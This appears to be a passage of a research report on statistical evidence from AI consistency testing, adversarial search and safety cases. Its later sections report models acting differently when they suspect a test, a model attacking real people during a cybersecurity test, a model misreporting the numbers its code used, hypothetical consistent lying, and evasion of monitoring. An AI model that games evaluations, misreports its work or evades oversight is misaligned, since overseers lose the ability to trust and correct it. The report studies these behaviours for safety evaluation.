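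Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They measured how much of a system's use falls into situations for which it has little data. When they divided 14 activities more finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they got 78 situations, and the poorly covered share rose. (They used the observed frequencies in these calculations rather than the Good–Turing estimate, which means that situations absent from the data counted for nothing.)

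However the categories are defined, $f_1/n$ doesn't account for inputs that the search can't produce. Böhme's example is a phone app that fails only when the battery is low, tested by a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery. Similarly, if none of a tester's question templates mentions a date, $f_1/n$ can fall almost to zero even though the search can't find a fault involving 29 February.

### Weighing the result by the quality of the search

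A null result is good evidence that a model is safe if the search would probably have found something in an unsafe one. Kaur turns this into a calculation. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the search finds a violation in a model with an unacceptable failure rate, and $q_0$ the probability that it finds one in a model with an acceptable rate. A null result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

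$$\Lambda = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If the search succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, $\Lambda$ is $0.1/0.9$, or one ninth. For a tester who began with even odds, finding nothing lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to 10%. Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Since $\log_2 9 = 3.17$, this null result provides 3.17 bits of evidence.

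| Success on unsafe models | Success on safe models | Odds divided by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 33% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.58 |

The percentages in the first three rows are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real searches. All three searches succeed on 90% of unsafe models, but their null results differ greatly in value as evidence. A report that gives only a search's success rate therefore doesn't show how informative its null results are. This can easily matter for contradictions, because a very good search may find some even in a safe model if "safe" means fewer than one contradiction in a billion questions.

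The last row roughly describes the genetic search in chess, which found a gap above 1.0 in one run out of three. If the search never reported such a gap in an engine that had none, a clean run would provide only 0.58 bits of evidence, and cutting the odds by a factor of ten would take six independent clean runs. Three runs are very little data, though, and the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 1% to 91%.

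Kaur counts a whole adaptive search as one trial because each test depends on the ones before it. Repeating the search counts as a second trial only if it starts over with a different operator or random seed. On this basis, five clean runs of the search in the first row would give 15.85 bits.

Runs may not be independent even if each starts fresh, because they can share a blind spot. Suppose the search always succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and never on the other 10%, which contradict themselves only on questions that the search can't generate. An unsafe model then has a 10% chance of passing five runs. If each run on a safe model has an independent 10% chance of finding a violation, a safe model has a 59% chance of passing all five. Five clean runs therefore reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 5.9, or 2.6 bits, which is less than the reduction from a single clean run.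 A different kind of search would help more than repeating the same one.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to fixed benchmarks, where the tests are independent and each one has the model's failure rate as its chance of failing. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the failure rate is $p$ or only half of $p$. For small $p$, a clean run of $n$ tests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about $e^{-np/2}$, so it at least halves them when

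$$p \ge \frac{2\ln 2}{n}.$$

With 100,000 tests, the boundary is $1.386/100{,}000$, or about 1.4 in 100,000, as Kaur says. For a failure rate of one in a million, a clean run of that length lowers the odds by only 5%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can't provide this evidence for very rare failures and that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

That conclusion depends on two choices. First, Kaur takes 100,000 as the most tests a benchmark could feasibly have, but a program can check consistency rules without human graders, and ten million tests would lower the boundary to 1.4 in ten million. Second, the tests have to distinguish a failure rate from half that rate, which is hard. A run of 100,000 tests with no failures is enough to tell whether a model fails once in 1,000 tests or once in a million.

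A good search can take far less work. When the failure rate is either one in 1,000 or half that, a clean run of the 90%-and-10% search provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark tests. Detecting and counting smaller violations also helps. They will be more common in any model that has them, so finding none in a test of the same length is stronger evidence.

### Trying the search on known violations

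To use Kaur's formula, a tester has to know how often the search succeeds on unsafe models. The tester can measure this directly by running the search on models with known violations, which Kaur calls positive controls. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. The success rate on safe models is harder to measure, because the tester first has to know that those models are safe.

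The F-16 experiment provides such a measurement because the researchers could make crashes rarer by raising the starting altitude. Part-X found a crash in all 50 runs when about 687 inputs in a million led to one, in 70% of runs when an estimated 4.9 in a million did, and in 8% when an estimated 3.3 in a million did. A run that finds no crash is therefore strong evidence against a fault as common as the first, but it provides only 0.12 bits of evidence against one as rare as the last, even if the search never raises a false alarm. Testers should report the success rate for faults of several sizes, since a single rate would not show this difference.

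There is less evidence on language models. The search of Qwen in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* found nothing, but the same method worked in only four of the six cases where it should have. If that success rate applied to Qwen, and the search never succeeded on a model without the weakness, the null result would provide 1.6 bits of evidence that Qwen lacks the weakness. But with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 22% to 96%, and at the lower end the result would provide less than 0.4 bits.

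None of the consistency studies described so far planted contradictions in a model to see whether a search would find them. This would be easy for black-box searches. The tester could place a small program between the search and the model that changes the answers to chosen questions. For example, the program could add 30 percentage points to the forecast for a question's negation whenever the question involves a leap day. The tester could make the fault rarer by limiting it to leap days after 2040, or to questions about one country. To test a white-box search, the tester would have to train the fault into a copy of the model, because the gradients the search uses wouldn't reflect a change made outside the network.

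Suppose the tester plants 40 faults, one at a time, and the search finds 32. Its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 91%. The tester then runs the search on the unaltered model and finds nothing. If the model has one real fault that is about as hard to find as the planted ones, the search had a 20% chance of missing it. If the model has two, and the search finds or misses each independently, it had a 4% chance of missing both. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the model doesn't have two such faults, but can't rule out one.

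This conclusion depends on how closely planted faults resemble real ones. A fault that a program adds has no milder contradictions around it, so a search that follows rising violation scores will have nothing to follow. Real faults may be easier to find, in which case the measured detection rate is too low. Training a fault into a model could make the measured rate too high if it also disturbs the answers to related questions, because the search could follow those disturbances to the fault. Testers can also use real contradictions from an earlier version of the model, but the faults that remain may be different. Later versions of the Go program KataGo resisted the attack that their developers knew about but lost to new ones.

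A further problem, Kaur points out, is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested and behave better during tests. If the positive control doesn't also behave better, the search will have a lower success rate on the real model than on the control, and a null result will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### When a model becomes harder to attack

A longer search without a violation doesn't necessarily mean a lower failure rate. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets injured. People looked for injuries it missed, and the researchers added those examples to its training. Afterwards, contractors took 44 minutes instead of 20 to find a new miss, or 26 instead of 13 with a software tool, but the classifier's performance on ordinary text stayed the same.

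If the contractors were equally likely to succeed in any minute, and those times are averages, a 20-minute search without the tool would have found nothing 37% of the time before the extra training and 63% after it. Someone who took the extra null results as a sign that users would see fewer failures would have been wrong. Conversely, if a developer fixes a contradiction that users meet every day but leaves a strange one in place, the failure rate falls, but an attacker who looks for strange questions will succeed as quickly as before.

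A tester who has both sampled at random and searched should therefore report both results.

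## What can a safety case claim from these tests?

A clean test shows how a model behaved on the test questions. Anyone deciding whether to release the model has to argue from that result to how it will behave in use. Companies in nuclear power and aviation set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s in industries that had relied on design rules to assure safety. Critics said the rules didn't encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively.

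### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The table applies them to an imaginary company whose model answers a million forecasting questions a year for insurers.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its use and the conditions under which the argument holds | Version 3 of the model, answering yes-or-no questions from insurers |
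| Objective | What must be true for the system to be safe enough | Contradictory forecasts affect fewer than one insurance decision a year |
| Argument | Claims that together imply the objective | Contradictions are rare, and the insurers' analysts catch most of them |
| Evidence | Results that support the claims | Random tests, a search, records of the analysts' checks |

The system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. The objective has to describe an outcome. "The company used the best search available" describes a process, so it can support the argument but can't be its conclusion.

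Critics also say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. A precise bound could add to the false assurance, since "7.5 in a million" looks rigorous even when it supports only a narrow claim.

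### Recording doubts and adding them up

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the developer to write down the argument and any doubts that could undermine it, called defeaters. One defeater for the insurance case is that some of the negated questions aren't true negations. The developer can show that the doubt is unfounded, or change the system or the argument to remove it. The developer has to explain why the risk from any remaining doubt, called a residual doubt, is small enough to accept.

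In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. They recommend bringing in outsiders explicitly to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They also separate a claim from how confident we should be in it. In the insurance case, "fewer than 7.5 in a million" would be part of the claim, and the confidence would be the chance that the claim is right.

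Small doubts about the parts of an argument add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyberattack argument. The fragment had only seven parts, all of which had to be true. To have 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, because $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%.

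The statistical part of an argument can meet that standard fairly easily. After 400,000 clean tests, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.3% raises the upper bound from 7.5 to 12.4 in a million. (A confidence level isn't quite a degree of belief, but raising either loosens the bound by a similar amount.) No calculation can similarly raise confidence that next year's questions will resemble last year's.

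Two separate arguments for a claim can support it better than one. If each leaves a 10% doubt and the doubts are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. A random sample and a search are not independent if they share a set of negations, because badly written negations would undermine both.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the confidence figures reproducible by using language models as the panel of experts who estimate them. A reviewer could check the panel's estimates against the rules for forecasts. If the panel assigns 90% to a claim and 20% to its negation, the inconsistency needs to be investigated before anyone relies on its estimates.

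### From a clean test to a claim about use

Suppose the insurance company draws 400,000 questions at random from last year's log. It asks the model each question and its negation in separate chats, and no pair has a violation score above 0.2. The argument might then go as follows.

1. The model produced no violation in 400,000 valid tests.
2. On questions like last year's, it therefore contradicts itself at most 7.5 times in a million.
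3. Next year's questions will be similar, so the same limit will apply.
4. With a million questions a year, there will be at most about eight contradictions.
5. The insurers' analysts catch nine out of ten bad forecasts, so contradictions will affect fewer than one decision a year.

Statistics supports only the move from the first step to the second. The other steps need their own evidence.

The objective covers only harm from contradictions, but a model can be consistent and wrong, so most harmful forecasts may not contradict anything. The company can estimate what share of errors its rules miss by running them on past mistakes. Suppose analysts have traced 200 bad forecasts to misread questions, and the negation rule flags 30 of them, or 15%. If the rule still flags 15% of such errors, up to 7.5 flagged errors in a million could mean up to 50 errors of this kind in a million, including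 those the rule misses. That share may well have fallen if the developer trained the model to obey the negation rule and so removed mainly the errors that the rule catches.

The third step fails if the reference distribution doesn't match use. Kaur points out that without an assumption connecting the two, a clean test puts no upper limit at all on the failure rate in use. The model might fail on a kind of question that almost never appears in the test but makes up most of the real traffic. One assumption that would work is that no question is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the test. With $P$ for the distribution in use, $Q$ for the test and $I(x)$ equal to 1 when question $x$ produces a violation,

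$$\sum_x P(x)\,I(x) \;\le\; c\sum_x Q(x)\,I(x).$$

If $c$ is 10, the bound rises to 75 in a million. But a new kind of question breaks the assumption, because the test contains none. If one question in 1,000 is about a new type of insurance, and the model might contradict itself on all of them, the bound rises to about 1,007 in a million, more than 130 times the original figure. Adding more questions from last year's log to the 400,000 tests would barely lower this bound.

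Kaur also compared two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. That makes them a poor sample of ordinary use, although they could still resemble what attackers ask, as their designers intended.

A clean search can support the argument too, but it doesn't lower the bound of 7.5 in a million. It supports a separate claim, that the model has no severe contradictions of the kinds the search can find. The strength of that claim depends on how often the search finds planted faults. Developers sometimes learn about a search's weakness only when they find something it missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic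 first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar or worse severity.

The argument also has to hold after the model is updated. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for additional training using a tenth of the original computing power. Once the system exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Such an allowance makes sense for capabilities, which developers can try to extrapolate. Nobody has shown that contradictions change so predictably, and fixing one rule doesn't reliably improve the others, so each new version needs its own test, which costs $4,000 for 400,000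 pairs at one cent per pair.

Repeated testing creates two statistical problems. First, if the company releases 20 versions and tests each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires 99.75% confidence for each version, which takes twice as many tests. The second problem arises when a developer responds to a violation by making a small change and testing again. A model with a true violation rate of 7.5 in a million has a 5% chance of passing 400,000 tests. If the changes make no difference, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The safety case should therefore report every attempt, including the failed ones.

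### How many violations a small rate allows

The number of violations grows with use, so the same bound can be reassuring for one service and alarming for another. The table assumes the true rate equals the upper bound.

| Questions a year | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0075 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 1 million | 7.5 | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 7,500 | Practically certain |

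A bound of 7.5 in a million still allows 7,500 violations in a billion uses. Users normally ask only one question from each pair, so they see a single forecast and not the contradiction. When the probabilities given for a question and its negation add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2, at least one of them must be wrong by more than 0.1, but it may be the one the user didn't ask for.

How much 7,500 violations matter depends on the harm each could cause. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the limit for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a model with a billion uses a year is to stay below that limit, each of the 7,500 violations can have at most about a one-in-75-billion chance of causing such an event. Consistency tests can't show that the chance is that low, so the developer would have to show that something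 else prevents the harm, such as the model having no control over anything dangerous.

Multiplying a rate by the number of uses also doesn't show how the violations cluster. If all 7,500 come from questions about leap days, they might arrive in the same week and lead every insurer to make the same mistake. An analyst who catches nine out of ten scattered errors might miss every error in a group of similar ones. The fifth step of the argument therefore needs evidence about related errors as well as an average catch rate.

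### Users who look for bad questions

A failure rate weights each question by how often people ask it. That is the right measure for accidents, but an attacker will choose a question that makes the model fail, however rarely other people ask it.

Suppose a betting company uses a model to price two contracts on each question, one that pays $1 if an event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. On one obscure question in a billion, the model prices them at 50 and 40 cents. Ordinary customers will probably never notice, but a customer who finds the question can buy both contracts for 90 cents, collect $1 whatever happens, and repeat the trade until the company stops it. If that customer publishes the trick and one in every 10,000 uses of the model then copies it, a billion uses will include 100,000 violations.

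Testers usually measure resistance to deliberate attacks by the effort an attack takes. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly 40 times as long. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work may deter a casual user, but it wouldn't deter a trader who stands to make a million dollars.

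A safety case should make separate claims about accidental contradictions and those that attackers elicit. For accidental contradictions, it can give a rate and the mix of questions that the rate covers. For attackers, it can state who searched, for how long and with what access, and how often the same people found planted contradictions. If a million people use the model, a few of them will probably have more time to search than the testers did.

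### Do contradictions reveal dishonesty?

Safety researchers disagree about whether consistency tests provide any evidence about a model that might be trying to deceive people. Fluri and colleagues think the failures they found in GPT-4 almost certainly came from poor reasoning and a poor understanding of the world. They expect such mistakes to become rarer as models improve, which would make the remaining contradictions a better sign of lying. They also suggest interrogating a model, or having a second model cross-examine it, so that a lying model would have to keep its story consistent through many follow-up questions.

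Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that detecting a deceptive model from its behaviour is probably harder than avoiding one, because such a model would behave well during tests in order to pass them. He therefore gives more priority to methods that examine how a model works inside. Fluri and colleagues partly agree and say they would switch if those methods worked better, but they use behavioural tests because these already work. They also think the two could be combined, since information from inside a model can help a tester find contradictions.

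The disagreement depends on how often lying causes a contradiction. Let $e$ be the rate at which honest mistakes cause violations and $l$ the additional rate from lies. A violation on one test then multiplies the odds that the model is dishonest by

$$\frac{e+l}{e}.$$

If $e$ is 1% and $l$ is 0.1%, a single violation multiplies the odds by only 1.1. If better reasoning cuts $e$ to one in 100,000 and $l$ stays the same, it multiplies them by 101, as Fluri and colleagues would expect. But a model that reasons better may also lie better, and if $l$ falls to one in a million, the factor is 1.1 again.

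A capable model could lie consistently without remembering its earlier answers. To hide that a bridge is unsafe, it could answer every question as an honest model would if the bridge were safe. Its forecasts for a collapse, a closure, and a collapse given a closure would then be consistent with each other, even in separate chats.

The argument about lying matters most when a test finds nothing, which is the result a safety case would normally cite. If $l$ is 0.1%, 400,000 tests without a contradiction would practically rule out this kind of dishonesty, but if $l$ is one in a million, they would lower the odds of it by only a third. A tester could roughly estimate $l$ by training a copy of the model to lie about a chosen subject and counting the contradictions, but a model that learned to deceive on its own might contradict itself less often.

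Recent models sometimes contradict themselves in ways that expose bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies an incident in which an Anthropic model tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In simulated repeats of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

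In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. Automatic graders had accused the model of cheating, and peralice initially thought they were wrong, but found the mismatch on closer inspection.

These cases support Fluri and colleagues' view that comparing a model's statements with its actions can reveal serious problems. They don't show that the models had hidden goals, and they don't answer Hubinger's objection, which concerns models that would avoid such obvious mismatches. They also show how much the choice of rule matters, since passing a million negation tests on football forecasts would have revealed neither problem.

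### Models that suspect a test

A random sample of questions represents real use only if the model treats the test as it would treat real use. Recent models often suspect that they are in a test. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.)

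The trend extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes findings by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly American levels within a few months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, compared with nearly 80% for Claude 4.5 Opus, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). The laboratory used openly fictional scenarios, which are easier to recognize as tests than ordinary questions are.

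A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any differently. Anthropic used an investigator with access to Mythos 5.2's internal activity to look for cases where it did. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

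Two experiments seem to disagree about whether telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. peralice added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change when they told a model only that it was in a test. Telling it what the test measured made a large difference, and naming the wrong purpose shifted its performance in the opposite direction from naming the right one. peralice's line mentioned behaviour, so it may have reduced cheating by hinting at the test's purpose. peralice's experiment was also small and used a single task for this comparison.

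Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Testers therefore can't assume that models always do better in tests than in real use. The gap between test and real-use results was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

Finding no contradictions can be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of 400,000 trials and never contradicts itself in those trials, but behaves normally in the other 4%. Only the remaining 16,000 trials then provide evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on the contradiction rate rises from 7.5 to about 190 in a million. Even that bound assumes the 16,000 trials used typical questions, but the model may have failed to suspect a test only on the simplest ones.

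The results also stop being independent pieces of evidence about use. If the model adopts a policy of answering carefully whenever it suspects a test, the same policy affects every result. Kaur shows that all the tests together can't then provide more information than the policy itself carries. Let $s$ be the chance that an unsafe model recognizes the whole test campaign and passes everything. Its chance of a clean run is

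$$s + (1-s)(1-p)^n,$$

which never falls below $s$, however large $n$ is. If $s$ is one half, a clean run can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe, even after a billion tests.

The 96% figure comes from an alignment test, and models may suspect a test at a different rate when asked forecasting questions. Consistency tests can be harder to recognize because the tester can ask each question in a separate chat. "Will the Senate pass the bill before July?" looks like something a user would ask, and the negated question doesn't appear in the same chat. Stilted wording such as "It is not the case that" could still reveal the test. The company can also check whether the model is less consistent for users by comparing its answers to logged questions with the answers users later receive to similar ones.

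A safety case might instead rely on a second system to catch bad answers or actions while the model is in use, but that safeguard may be weakening too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from UK AISI's tests that many properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are getting weaker, some faster than expected.

### What developers have published

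Developers' public reports rarely state a bound on a failure rate. Kaur reviewed nine documents on leading models and found only one result for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests. None of the documents gave enough information to judge whether the tests were independent.

The model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model, shows how a rate can be ambiguous. Four of 328 prompts produced a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

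Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured like a safety case, with numbered claims and supporting claims below them. It lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Its main claims are stated in words rather than rates, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Verbal claims may be more honest than a number for a risk that nobody can sample, but they make it hard to tell what evidence would have changed the conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's later assessment of biological risk, asking what result would have crossed the threshold. He nevertheless agrees that it wasn't crossed, and tentatively accepts the company's rating of misalignment risk as low.

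Even when a developer publishes both a count and a total, the total may be the wrong denominator. Anthropic reported four break-ins among 481 million transcripts, or about eight in a billion, but most of those transcripts came from settings where a break-in may not have been possible. The first scan covered only tests in which the company thought the model could have reached the internet, and its rate was 21 in a million, about 2,500 times higher. Neither rate estimates how often break-ins would occur with ordinary users.

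The closest published figure to the bound in the insurance example comes from OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 conversations. OpenAI set a limit of 2.86 in 100,000 on the rate of each new kind of misbehaviour that the audit might have missed.

UK AISI worded its findings carefully without giving a bound. It found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. It cautioned that this doesn't show that models will never undermine such work, because the models may have behaved differently during testing and the tests covered few scenarios.

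### A claim the evidence could support

If the insurance company had also planted 40 contradictions, found 32 of them with its search, and then found none when it ran the same search on the unaltered model, it could defend the following claim.

> The developer drew 400,000 questions at random from those that insurers asked last year, and put each question and its negation to version 3 of the model in separate chats. The two probabilities in every pair added up to between 0.8 and 1.2. Assuming the tests were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of sums outside that range is 7.5 in a million for questions like these under test conditions. The same bound applies to next year's questions if they are similar and the model answers users as it answered the test. A separate search found 32 of 40 planted contradictions but no real ones. The developer doesn't know whether the model behaves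 differently when it suspects a test. These results apply only to version 3, and do not show that the forecasts are accurate, that the model is honest, or that a determined user could not find a contradiction.
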